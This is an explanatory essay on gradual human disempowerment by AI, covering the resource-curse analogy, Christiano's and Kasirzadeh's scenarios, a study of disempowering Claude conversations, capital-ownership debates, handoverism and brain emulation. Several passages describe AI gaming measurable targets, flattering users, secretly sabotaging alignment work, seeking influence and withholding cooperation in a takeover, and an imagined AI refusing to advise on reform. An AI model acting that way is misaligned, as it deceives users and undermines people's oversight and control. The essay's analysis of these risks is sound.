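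Governments that relied on AI instead of their citizens for revenue would not necessarily neglect those citizens. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and autocrats had ruled both countries since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, it fell only from 263 to 109. One explanation is that some oil-rich rulers, including Oman's, faced a credible threat of revolt and built welfare states to keep people content. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a government with AI surveillance and armed drones.

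Norway has done better still. It had been a stable democracy with little corruption for decades before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. This suggests that good institutions can survive if people build them before the money arrives. But Norway still needs human soldiers, officials and oil workers, so it doesn't show what would happen to a democracy that needed almost no human workers.

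The economist Paul Krugman calls the resource curse itself a "familiar though controversial proposition". Most published research finds that resource wealth harms democracy, but some credible studies find no effect, or find one only in certain places or periods. The intelligence curse is therefore a reasonable warning about the incentives governments would have, but a much weaker prediction of what they would do.

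### Why the checks could fail together

Kulveit and colleagues argue that fixing people's loss of influence in one area can make it worse in another, so we may not be able to rely on governments to restrain companies and voters to restrain governments. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government responds by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. This protects people's welfare, but it makes them depend on the government for money when the government no longer depends on their taxes. If officials stopped payments to people who criticised them, the government would lose no revenue.

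Other remedies could also move the danger elsewhere. A government that protected people from AI propaganda would have to decide what counted as propaganda, which would give officials more control over what citizens hear. More referendums would give the public more direct power over the government, but they would also give more power to whoever shaped public opinion. Companies with a stake in AI already own most of the largest social media sites.

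Companies can use the same connections to protect themselves. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to influence both government policy and public attitudes to smoking. Many governments eventually restricted smoking, so this kind of influence can be overcome. But the public had an advantage because governments and companies still needed its votes, taxes and work.

Nobody knows how quickly such a spiral would progress. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, estimates that the loss would become irreversible after 15 to 20 years if nobody intervened, but the estimate comes from a simulation rather than observation.

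### Earlier accounts of a slow loss of control

Christiano described a similar process in *What failure looks like* (2019). He started from the fact that some goals are much easier to measure than others. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than it can tell how safe people are. If it tells a powerful AI system to reduce reported crime, the system may find it easier to discourage people from reporting crimes than to prevent crimes.

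At first, people would notice the problem and choose a better measure, such as a survey of crime victims. Then the AI might find ways to influence the survey. As the tricks became harder to understand, people would need AI to design the measures and check the results, and that AI would also be pursuing something measurable. Companies would make useful products at first but end up manipulating their customers, and advisers would persuade investors that their money was changing the world when it wasn't. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because, as Christiano put it, "People really will be getting richer for a while."

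He also described a more violent ending. Training might produce some systems that seek influence, because performing well in training would help them gain it. They would behave well as long as people could still shut them down and recover. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack might cause several systems to fail at once, and others would stop cooperating. Military leaders might find that their orders were not carried out.

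Christiano described what could happen if developers fail to make AI do what people want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence even if developers succeed. Christiano also thought faster progress would make these problems worse, though he was worried even about a takeoff lasting several years. If takeoff was fast enough, he expected the same basic problems to occur inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world. He later added that the gradual stage might be short, with perhaps about a year between people losing the ability to steer society and AI taking over by force. The loss of influence could therefore be gradual, in that it happens in many steps, and still be quick.

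In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) also describes many small steps, but they end in a sudden collapse. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, which a single superintelligence causes abruptly, with an "accumulative" one, in which ordinary harms from AI weaken society until a shock brings it down. In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made rational public debate almost impossible, and the richest 0.1% of people own more than 70% of the world's wealth. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots begin, and governments can't organise a joint response because people trust neither their governments nor each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

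In her story, institutions stop working, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that may work extremely well but no longer serve people. Blackouts and riots are hard to miss, but an efficient government that increasingly ignores its citizens might seem fine for years.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, and points out how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The example supports her claim that a shock can spread around the world, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it doesn't show that the damage would be permanent.

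Estimates of the overall risk vary widely. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that people will gradually hand control to AI in a way that leads to their extinction, most likely starting in the 2030s. His figure is a personal judgement, and there is no record of similar events to check it against. 80,000 Hours is "very uncertain" how likely the various scenarios are.

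### What a study of 1.5 million conversations found

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about how AI affects its users. It examined 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and the other two researchers had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

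The researchers counted a person as disempowered if the person's beliefs were false, their value judgements weren't really their own, or their actions went against their values. They could rarely tell this from one conversation, so they mainly looked for conversations that could disempower someone. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that the government was stalking them, declare that a user's partner was abusive, or write all of a user's messages to someone they were dating.

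One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. When the researchers compared its ratings with human ones, over 95% were within one level of each other. That is accurate enough to find broad patterns, but many ratings in rare categories could still be wrong.

| What the researchers looked for | How often they found it |
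|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs | 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Severe potential to distort actions | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |

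Some users sent messages that Claude had written and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates of harm are probably higher, because many people who regret following advice never tell the assistant. Even rare problems can affect many people. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if an assistant behaved like Claude, had similar users and held 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

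About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Personal subjects became more common, but this doesn't fully explain the rise, because the share also rose within those subjects. The rise might still be misleading, because people who rate conversations aren't typical users, and as Claude made fewer simple mistakes, complaints about them may have become a smaller part of the sample. People may also have become more comfortable telling Claude about their problems.

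Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average, even when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but not when they had acted against their values and often regretted it. This is a small-scale version of Christiano's problem. A company can easily measure whether users liked an answer, but not whether it was good for them. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model of the kind that Anthropic uses to score answers during training. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't much change how common disempowering responses were, so training an AI to score well with such a model wouldn't reliably remove them.

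### From individual users to whole societies

The study supports the idea that some people willingly let AI make personal decisions for them, but it provides much less evidence about whether societies will lose control. A worker can understand exactly how AI is replacing them and object to it, and still be unable to stop it. Sharma and colleagues note that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much of the individual harm they measured.

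They suggest one way the two could be connected. Before AI replaces people completely, teams of people and AI will probably compete with people working alone. If the teams are more productive, they will win business, even if their human members have got used to letting AI decide what matters. Companies and newspapers could then drift from human values while still employing plenty of people. That is plausible, but the study didn't follow any teams or compare their decisions with those of people working without AI.

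The results for software show that the measure doesn't capture AI taking over human work. Software development made up about 40% of conversations and had some of the lowest rates of potential disempowerment, since a programmer who asks Claude to fix a bug rarely ends up believing something false or feeling guilty. But AI has also taken over a large amount of skilled human work in software. For the economic part of the argument, a conversation in which Claude does a programmer's job well may matter more than one in which it gives bad advice about an ex-partner.

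Better evidence would have to come from institutions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the role of AI in courts, policymaking and the security services. If AI took over more of this work but boards and ministers still often overruled it without serious consequences, that would count against their argument. If officials kept the right to overrule AI but hardly ever used it, researchers would need to find out whether the officials agreed with its decisions or no longer felt able to challenge them.

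## Would aligned AI, ownership of capital or public resistance prevent a slow loss of influence?

Aligned AI, ownership of capital and public resistance would probably all help, but none reliably protects ordinary people. If AI does what its owners want, the owners should keep their influence, so humanity as a whole is fairly unlikely to slowly lose control. But most people own very little and could still lose their influence to the few who own a lot. Public resistance might prevent that. In 2026 most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast or should slow down, but they haven't yet forced a slowdown.

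### Would owning the capital be enough?

AI could leave companies and governments with little need for human work, but people would still own the AI. Davidson's main objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) rests on this. If AI systems earn no wages, all the income they generate goes to the people who own chips, power stations and companies. Even if AI systems did earn wages, companies could create new systems so easily that competition might push wages down to the cost of running them. Governments could also tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people.

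Davidson therefore expects a small group of shareholders, executives and officials to hold most of the power. He doesn't expect humanity as a whole to lose power unless the AI is misaligned. In what he calls very rough notes, he guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

This objection barely applies to most people. Someone who loses their job and owns no shares has lost their economic influence, whether AI systems or a few hundred billionaires gain it. Who gains it matters more for what happens afterwards, since a human elite might share its wealth, and its members at least need food and a habitable planet. Davidson agrees that most people could lose influence without anyone planning it, which distinguishes this route from an AI-enabled coup.

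Kulveit doubts that even the owners would be safe. Property is a legal claim that has value only while the state enforces it. People without wages would depend on the state to protect their investments and to pass on the taxes it collects from AI companies. They might also own money in name without controlling it. Kulveit's example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. When its predecessors collected customs duties in the thirteenth century, the king had a large say in the process and could spend the money. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he now has almost no say.

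But English kings resisted losing this power. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. If AI systems had to defeat a few governments before the rest gave in, that would look much more like a takeover than a gradual loss of influence.

Davidson answers the point about property by saying that wealth already depends on the state. That is true, but a worker who loses their savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses their pension may have nothing to live on. If AI did all the work, everyone would be in the pensioner's position because no one could earn a wage.

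### How quickly could people's share of wealth leak away?

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that people could lose most of the economy even if they owned all of it at the start and everything stayed peaceful. If AI systems keep and invest even a little of the wealth created in each round of growth, people's share shrinks every round.

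Suppose people start with everything and their share falls by 2% a year. After fifty years they have 0.98⁵⁰ of the total, or about 36%. The result is very sensitive to the size of the leak:

| Yearly fall in people's share | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 2% | 82% | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 28% | 8% | 0.6% |

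People could get much richer in the meantime. If total wealth grew by 10% a year, it would be 117 times as large after fifty years, and a 36% share would be worth about 43 times what people started with. Millidge also expects living standards to rise during this period. He thinks people's political power would outlast their economic power, and that the transition would take many decades or even centuries.

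Nobody knows how much of the gains on people's investments AI systems would keep. For people's share of wealth to fall by 2% a year while total wealth grows by 10%, AI systems would have to keep about 22% of those gains. If they kept only 1%, people would still own about 96% of all wealth after fifty years. Millidge thinks they would keep far more than 1%, because established owners probably get less than half of the new value even in today's economy.

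How quickly people's share of wealth falls also depends on how quickly wealth grows. If wealth doubled every year and AI systems again kept 22% of the gains, people's share would fall to 36% in about nine years instead of fifty. A slower takeoff would give people longer to notice the loss and change the rules.

Millidge bases his case on what happened to landowning aristocrats. They had most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began, and canals, railways and factories needed enormous investment. Within 100 to 200 years they were a minor force at best. Most of the growth was in new kinds of business that they didn't own, and they couldn't buy a share of every business because many of the best firms started small and paid for their growth from their own profits.

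Landlords also didn't know how much rent to charge industrialists. They knew roughly how much grain a field would yield, so they could set a farm tenant's rent to take nearly everything he didn't need to live on. But they had no idea what a factory on the same field would earn, and the industrialist kept whatever it earned beyond the rent. People who lend money or computers to AI-run businesses might know just as little about what those businesses could afford to pay.

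However, the industrialist was a person who could legally own a factory. The aristocrats' wealth passed to other people, and most of Millidge's mechanisms would also move wealth to people today unless AI systems could own property. Davidson doesn't see why competition would lead to AI systems owning property. An AI system that trades without supervision can make as much money when the investor keeps the profits as when the AI system does. Millidge sees little direct economic incentive to build fully independent AI agents, though he thinks companies might build them gradually or by mistake.

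People are more likely to lose control of companies than ownership of them. Shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers do, and rarely interfere. If the managers were AI systems that thought faster than any shareholder and dealt mostly with each other, people might own all the shares and still have little idea what the company was doing. Ownership statistics would not show this loss of control.

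Good AI investment advice could stop people from gradually losing their wealth. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, describes an argument that everyone would have about equally good AI advisers, so they would all earn the same return and keep the same share of wealth. That would protect people who already own a lot, but people with no savings would have nothing to invest and no job to earn money from.

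Millidge wants to prevent this loss of influence by stopping anyone from creating AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves. He would still allow AI agents that carry out limited tasks under human instruction, and he thinks laws that require human oversight could remove much of the pressure to give them more autonomy.

### Would AI advisers warn people in time?

An honest and very capable AI could tell people if they were losing influence, and Davidson relies heavily on this. He thinks dozens of people control the leading states and AI companies, and that all of them would want to know if they were about to lose power and could ask an aligned AI. They would also deal with the same rivals repeatedly, which makes agreements easier to keep, and AI could help them negotiate.

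Kulveit thinks this exaggerates how much freedom such people have. A chief executive has to keep the company growing to keep the job, and usually comes to believe sincerely in that goal. A government's AI would presumably serve the government as an institution, so it might not side with a minister against the government. Officials could instead make the AI loyal to the president personally, but that would turn a republic into something close to a dictatorship.

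He imagines what might happen when somebody does ask. The AI politely confirms that people are gradually losing power and that only a massive reform of government would stop it. It then says it can't advise on destabilising the government, because that would be illegal, and offers advice on mental health instead.

Leaders can also ignore good advice. Hugo Chávez imposed price controls as president of Venezuela, even though he could have asked the world's best economists, who would have told him that the controls would do harm.

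People have had warnings about AI without a superintelligence to provide them. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for a more moderate pace after several incidents in which AI agents intruded on other organisations' systems. President Trump rejected a slowdown, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". Both had heard the warnings but disagreed about what would happen to whoever slowed down.

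Competition could make even accurate advice useless. Suppose two companies start out the same size. The first lets AI make every decision and grows by 10% a year. The second spends time and money keeping people in charge. If this slows its growth to 9% a year, it will still make up about 39% of their combined size after fifty years. If its growth slows to 5%, its share will be about 9%.

So a lot depends on how much keeping people in charge slows a company down. The second company can probably survive if AI can explain a decision well enough for a director to approve it in a minute, but probably not if its directors need a week to discuss what its rival settles in seconds.

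The first company's owners have not necessarily lost control, either. They may no longer make business decisions but still choose how to spend the profits. They keep that control as long as the AI hands over the money when they ask and somebody can still make it do so.

### Could AI stay slightly misaligned?

The slow loss of influence is easiest to imagine with AI that is slightly misaligned. Such AI flatters its users, games its performance targets and tells managers what they want to hear, but doesn't plot against anyone. Davidson doubts that AI would stay like this for long, because while people were losing influence, millions of superintelligent systems would be working on alignment for them, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person.

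If these systems were aligned well enough to make some progress on alignment, they would help build better-aligned successors, which would make further progress. If they were too badly aligned, they might secretly sabotage the work, and people would face an ordinary AI takeover. They might also aim for high scores regardless of whether their work was correct. Davidson thinks people would probably notice this, since the systems wouldn't be trying to hide it.

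His argument assumes that people would want the problem solved. In the study of Claude conversations, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations that could disempower them. A company that removed this behaviour might lose customers to one that kept it.

Davidson worked out his own version of this and found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, with hundreds of other firms adapting their models for particular customers. Most people choose AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks. Some still insist on the truth and can buy AI that provides it, but they tend to start fewer AI companies and use less AI, so their share of the economy shrinks. Others come to believe that AI deserves to pursue its own projects, even worthless ones, and stop caring what happens in twenty years. In this scenario,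 researchers may know how to align AI properly, but too few customers ask for aligned AI.

Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit means AI that does what its developer wants and approves of, and deals tolerably well with conflicts between those wishes. He thinks people could lose their influence to such AI, but agrees that they wouldn't if AI carried out what humanity would want after full reflection, which is a far more ambitious goal. Davidson thinks even the modest kind of alignment would make a slow loss of influence much less worrying than AI that seeks power.

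Davidson also thinks most work on this problem can wait. A takeover or a coup might leave no time to respond, whereas people could study a slow loss of influence as it happened, with help from better AI. This is an advantage of a slow takeoff, but only if people act while their votes, jobs and money still give them influence.

### Would people fight back?

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that scenarios of slow decline treat the public too much like bystanders. He finds that the only feedback in the accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh makes things worse, with each loss leading to another and hardly anything countering the decline. Kulveit and colleagues do mention revolt, but they assume that security forces using AI would contain it.

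People have often resisted new machines. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Jedlička thinks AI could similarly divide society between people whose living depends on the AI industry and people who have lost their work or independence to it. Many in the second group would be skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. Hollywood's writers, for example, went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI.

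Resistance could begin before AI has done much harm. Even a sound bank fails if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. In the same way, people might strike, riot or elect radical governments because they expect superintelligence, whether or not it is close. Jedlička calls this kind of upheaval a "social singularity".

Resistance could still fail. The Luddites won little that lasted. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the looms spread despite the attacks. Jedlička argues only that a slow loss of influence could branch, stall or reverse, and that a scenario without any conflict is therefore unlikely to come true as written.

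American opinion in 2026 gives him some support:

- **AI in general.** In a Pew survey reported by Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. Four other surveys asked different questions and also found more negative views than positive ones.
- **Its pace.** Hendrix compares five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down.
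- **Human control.** Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten want AI kept under human control.
- **Superintelligence.** More than half of voters oppose companies building it, according to Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*.
- **Data centres.** Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) gives the results of a poll in which about two-thirds opposed building new ones in the United States. Even more opposed having one in their own community.

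These opinions have not yet had much effect. People demonstrated outside OpenAI's developer conference in September, but Jedlička accepts that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. The Trump administration has refused to slow down, and the poll in Fortune found little confidence in either party to manage AI, which makes it hard for voters to settle the issue through an election.

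Some of the people AI is replacing don't object. An essay in The New Republic describes an experienced software engineer who now tells one AI agent to write code and another to test it, and then reviews the result. The engineer seemed proud of being "more like an AI manager". Workers who see their replacement as a promotion are unlikely to start a labour movement like the large ones that industrialisation helped to produce.

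Public resistance might also fade if people got richer as they lost influence, which could happen for decades in a slow takeoff. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports on a survey of eleven countries from spring 2024. Majorities in every country wanted an independent authority to regulate generative AI, from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom. But demand for strict rules on AI at work fell sharply when the scenario included new jobs as well as job losses. That suggests people would resist a painful loss of influence much more than a comfortable one.

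Workers have the most power before AI can do their jobs, because a strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers. Opponents of data centres may keep their leverage longer, because a data centre needs land, electricity and usually a permit, however few people work in it.

### Is it bad to hand over control?

A commenter on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* agrees that people will probably lose power to AI even in a peaceful and gradual takeoff, but doesn't think this is necessarily bad. On this view, if AI systems have interests, insisting on human control is a kind of group loyalty, much like an aristocrat's loyalty to his class. Few people now regret that aristocrats lost power. Other people gained influence, and many aristocratic families stayed comfortable.

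This comparison has two problems. The people who gained from the aristocrats' decline had lives and interests, and nobody knows whether AI systems do. Aristocrats could also find work, marry into industrial families and rely on laws that protected everyone, but people with nothing to offer AI systems would depend on those systems continuing to respect their property and safety.

Davidson argues for handing decisions to AI without assuming that AI has interests. He points out that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that AI well aligned with them could do better on every count. He compares human decision-makers in such a world to a ten-year-old making big decisions. Letting AI decide might even give people more effective control, because they would be more likely to get what they wanted.

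That is convincing for decisions people can take back. A patient can benefit from an operation without understanding every step, and can still refuse the next one or ask another surgeon's opinion. It is less convincing for a permanent handover to AI, because people would never take charge again, whereas Davidson's ten-year-old will do so when he or she grows up.

The writer Ruxandra Teslo objects to this permanent version, which its critics call "handoverism". In *Handing over humanity* (2026), she says that after moving to San Francisco she found that many people there considered rule by a benevolent AI one of the better possible outcomes. She quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would be willing to tell a godlike AI to "arrange the world as you see fit" once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned.

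Teslo asks how anyone could ever be sure of that. If people were wrong and had given up the power to change course, they couldn't correct the mistake. This reason for keeping control would be much weaker if researchers found a reliable way to verify an AI's aims.

Her other objection would remain, which is that people should be able to direct their own future. She doubts that democracy would mean much if an AI did this for them, and she asks when most of humanity is supposed to have agreed to this. Long and pleasant lives under a perfectly benevolent ruler would not answer this objection. It may be decisive for people who value self-determination for its own sake, but it will seem weak to anyone who cares only about welfare.

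Most Americans do not seem to want this future. In *Building an unpopular world* (2026), Teslo reports that the polling firm Blue Rose Research surveyed slightly more than 2,000 Americans and found that they did not consider Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable. Support is much higher among specialists, if Teslo is right. Williams (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that Teslo estimates 30–40% of the AI safety community favours a handover, and that the view is even more common inside AI companies.

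Prominent people in the industry deny that this is their plan. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Being Against Handoverism* that Amodei has rejected the idea, as have the alignment researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak. Williams thinks Amodei's writing and the more explicit statements of other Anthropic leaders suggest otherwise. Mowshowitz finds Amodei's denial consistent with his earlier public statements.

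It is less clear what they would do instead. Barak wants aligned and closely monitored AI systems to stay ahead of dangerous ones, so that people remain in charge. By Mowshowitz's account, this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. The only alternative Mowshowitz knows of that isn't at least as bad as a handover is not building superintelligence. He also quotes an OpenAI employee, known online as roon, who thinks a handover is easy to oppose in principle, but that organisations that bet on AI have done so well that they end up giving more and more of themselves over to it, whatever they set out to do.

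## Could people without enhancements compete with AI and enhanced people?

People could try to keep up with AI, instead of handing control to it, by improving their own brains or connecting them to machines. People without brain implants, genetic enhancement or other changes that raise their abilities probably couldn't compete for long with AI that did everything they do at lower cost. In a takeoff lasting a few years, enhancement would probably come too late to help them. But people who can't compete may still live well if they own property and stronger rivals have reasons to respect it.

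### Who would the rivals be?

AI systems are the most immediate rivals. They are cheap to copy and can run faster than human thought. A developer can send an improved version to every computer that runs the system, whereas a surgeon who learns a new technique has to teach it to colleagues a few at a time. Copies of one system also start with the same aims, which should help them coordinate. Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI may outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

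Teams of people and AI already exist. An accountant with good AI tools can take on more clients than one without, and the clients can still hold a person responsible for mistakes.

A third, hypothetical rival is a brain emulation, a software copy of a particular human brain that would think as the original did. Researchers would scan a preserved brain, work out how its cells connect, and run a model of them on a computer. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compares this to moving a program to a new kind of computer without understanding how the program works. Emulations could be as fast and as easy to copy as AI, but they would be harder to improve because their makers wouldn't know what most of the parts did.

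Brain emulations are also much further away. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on them. The largest piece of human brain mapped in enough detail to show the connections between cells is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole brain. Researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish, but at that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion.

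Researchers have got furthest with the fruit fly. In March 2026, Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's 139,255 brain neurons to a simulated body, which then walked and groomed itself. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the simulated fly can't form memories, so it can't learn. In September, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. The map covers about 166,700 neurons, and a human brain has about 500,000 times as many.

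A map of a brain's wiring isn't enough, either. Zanichelli and colleagues say researchers can't yet work out what a brain does from its wiring alone, and nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. They also distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the causes of behaviour, from a simulation, which reproduces only the behaviour. An AI trained on someone's diary might imitate their style well, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event the diary left out. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. Even if the model works, it could be a simulation rather than an emulation.

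Hanson expected researchers to copy the brain before they could build human-level AI. In a later talk about his book on emulations, *The Age of Em*, he estimated that ordinary progress in software would take two to four centuries to reach human level. AI has since progressed faster than that estimate implied. His account of emulations is still useful, though, because much of it follows from the fact that emulations can be copied, which is also true of AI.

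People without enhancements would face competition from AI before they faced it from enhanced people. Brain implants so far mostly restore abilities that people have lost. By September 2025, Neuralink had given implants to twelve people with severe paralysis, who could use them to control a computer by thought. This can transform a patient's life, but healthy people can already control a computer by hand. Making healthy people much cleverer would require a different kind of implant, followed by years of safety trials.

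Genetic enhancement would take longer, because a child conceived at the end of 2026 won't turn 18 until 2045. Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, most of them very slightly, so choosing between embryos is easier than editing one. Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that picking the embryo with the best genetic score would add about 2.5 IQ points on average. Genetic prediction has since improved, and in 2025 the company Herasight began offering to rank embryos by predicted intelligence.

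### What happens when workers can be copied

People have become richer over the past two centuries partly because the population has grown more slowly than the economy. Bostrom (2009) puts world population growth at just over 1% a year and economic growth at about 3% over the preceding three decades. Population growth has since fallen slightly below 1%.

A digital workforce could grow much faster because a copy doesn't have to grow up or go to school. At 1% a year, a human population grows by about a tenth in ten years. A digital workforce that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold. Suppose there are 8 billion people and 8 million digital workers, each able to do one person's work:

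| Year | People | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 billion | 8 million |
| 5 | 8.4 billion | 256 million |
| 10 | 8.8 billion | 8.2 billion |
| 20 | 9.8 billion | 8.4 trillion |

For the first five years, digital workers might look like a useful addition to the workforce. They outnumber people soon after year ten, and ten years later there are more than 800 of them for each person. Shortages of chips or electricity would probably slow their growth before then, but it could also be faster. Hanson suggests that an economy of emulations might double every few weeks. At one doubling a month, the first thousandfold increase would take ten months. Fitch notes in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* that Hanson puts the chance of his forecast being completely accurate at less than one in a thousand.

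Hanson illustrates what would happen next with an emulated contract lawyer. An investor offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if she thinks the copy could earn enough to repay the loan and have a life worth living. She keeps agreeing to more copies as long as wages stay high enough. Even if other lawyers refuse to be copied, wages for contract law fall to the lowest pay that any capable emulation will accept. A large share of all contract lawyers may end up being copies of her.

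The lawyers who remain would also have unusual values. They would be willing to work for very little and would value life even when it was hard. Investors would look for such people because they would be the most likely to repay their loans. Hanson expects selection to favour emulations that earn the most in the long run and spend nothing on pleasures that don't make them more productive. He thinks those that copied themselves as recklessly as possible would run out of money. Emulations might also come to see deleting a copy as no worse than forgetting what happened at a party.

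A small advantage can let one group greatly outnumber another if it is repeated many times. Suppose workers who never rest can afford 5% more copies of themselves in each round than workers who keep some time for friends and music. If the two groups start out equal, the second makes up 38% of the total after ten rounds, 8% after fifty and less than 1% after a hundred. Fifty rounds would take well over a thousand years for humans, because each round takes a generation, but only about four years for emulations if they made new copies every month.

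Bostrom took this argument further in his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*. He imagined emulations replacing parts of their own minds with standard modules that did the same job better. Each replacement would make an emulation more competitive, but eventually nothing conscious might be left. In a second scenario, the workers are still conscious, but competition has removed play, humour, love and art from their lives because these don't pay. In both cases, technology could keep advancing and the economy could keep growing, with nobody left to enjoy them. This could happen without anyone wanting it, as long as whatever reproduced and earned fastest kept taking a larger share.

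However, Bryan Caplan replied to Hanson on the economics blog Econlib (2016) that people would at first control which brains were copied, and could pick docile ones. A commenter there wondered why anyone would want software that reproduced human greed and laziness. AI companies already do something similar when they train models to be helpful and polite, because customers pay for that. So selection could favour digital workers that suit people, as long as people do the choosing. If AI systems ran most companies and bought most of the software, the models that suited those systems would succeed.

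Bostrom thought that reliably steering this kind of evolution might require a "singleton", a single authority at the top of the world order, such as a world government. If only one country limited copying, it would fall behind countries that didn't. But an authority powerful enough to control who could reproduce anywhere in the world would be very dangerous if the wrong people controlled it.

### What difference would the speed of takeoff make?

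In a takeoff lasting weeks or months, enhancement would hardly matter. That wouldn't be enough time to finish a safety trial of a new implant, let alone for a generation of genetically enhanced children to grow up.

If takeoff lasted a few years, AI might find much better ways to enhance people, but probably after overtaking them. People would then need AI systems, or their owners, to let them catch up. That could work if the AI was aligned and its owners were generous, but in that case people would already be fairly safe.

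Only a takeoff lasting decades would give people much time to enhance themselves first. The benefits of enhancement could be very unequal. If an implant cost $200,000 and raised its owner's earnings by $50,000 a year, it would pay for itself in four years. The owner could then save for the next model, while someone who couldn't raise the first $200,000 would fall further behind with each upgrade. Loans or public funding could prevent this, much as they let people without rich parents go to university.

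Enhanced people would be less threatening rivals than AI in some ways. They would have unenhanced parents and friends, need the same food and air as everyone else, and take about twenty years to raise a child. If 1% of babies were genetically enhanced each year, they would still make up less than 1% of the population after several decades. But enhanced people could gain power far out of proportion to their numbers if they also controlled the best AI.

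Delay doesn't necessarily make the change fairer. Hanson points out that if politicians delayed emulation while computers kept improving, the first emulations would be cheaper to copy and could run faster from the start. Billions of copies of the first few dozen might then take almost every job before anyone else could be emulated. On this argument, starting early with slow and expensive emulations would give more people a chance to take part. A slowdown that also covered computer hardware would avoid most of the problem.

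### Could people keep up by merging with machines?

Some people hope to avoid competing with AI by making it part of themselves. Elon Musk has given this as a reason for founding Neuralink. If AI became an extension of a person's mind, that person's wishes could guide it, and improving the AI would also make the person more capable. If most people had access to this technology, it might also prevent a few companies from holding all the power.

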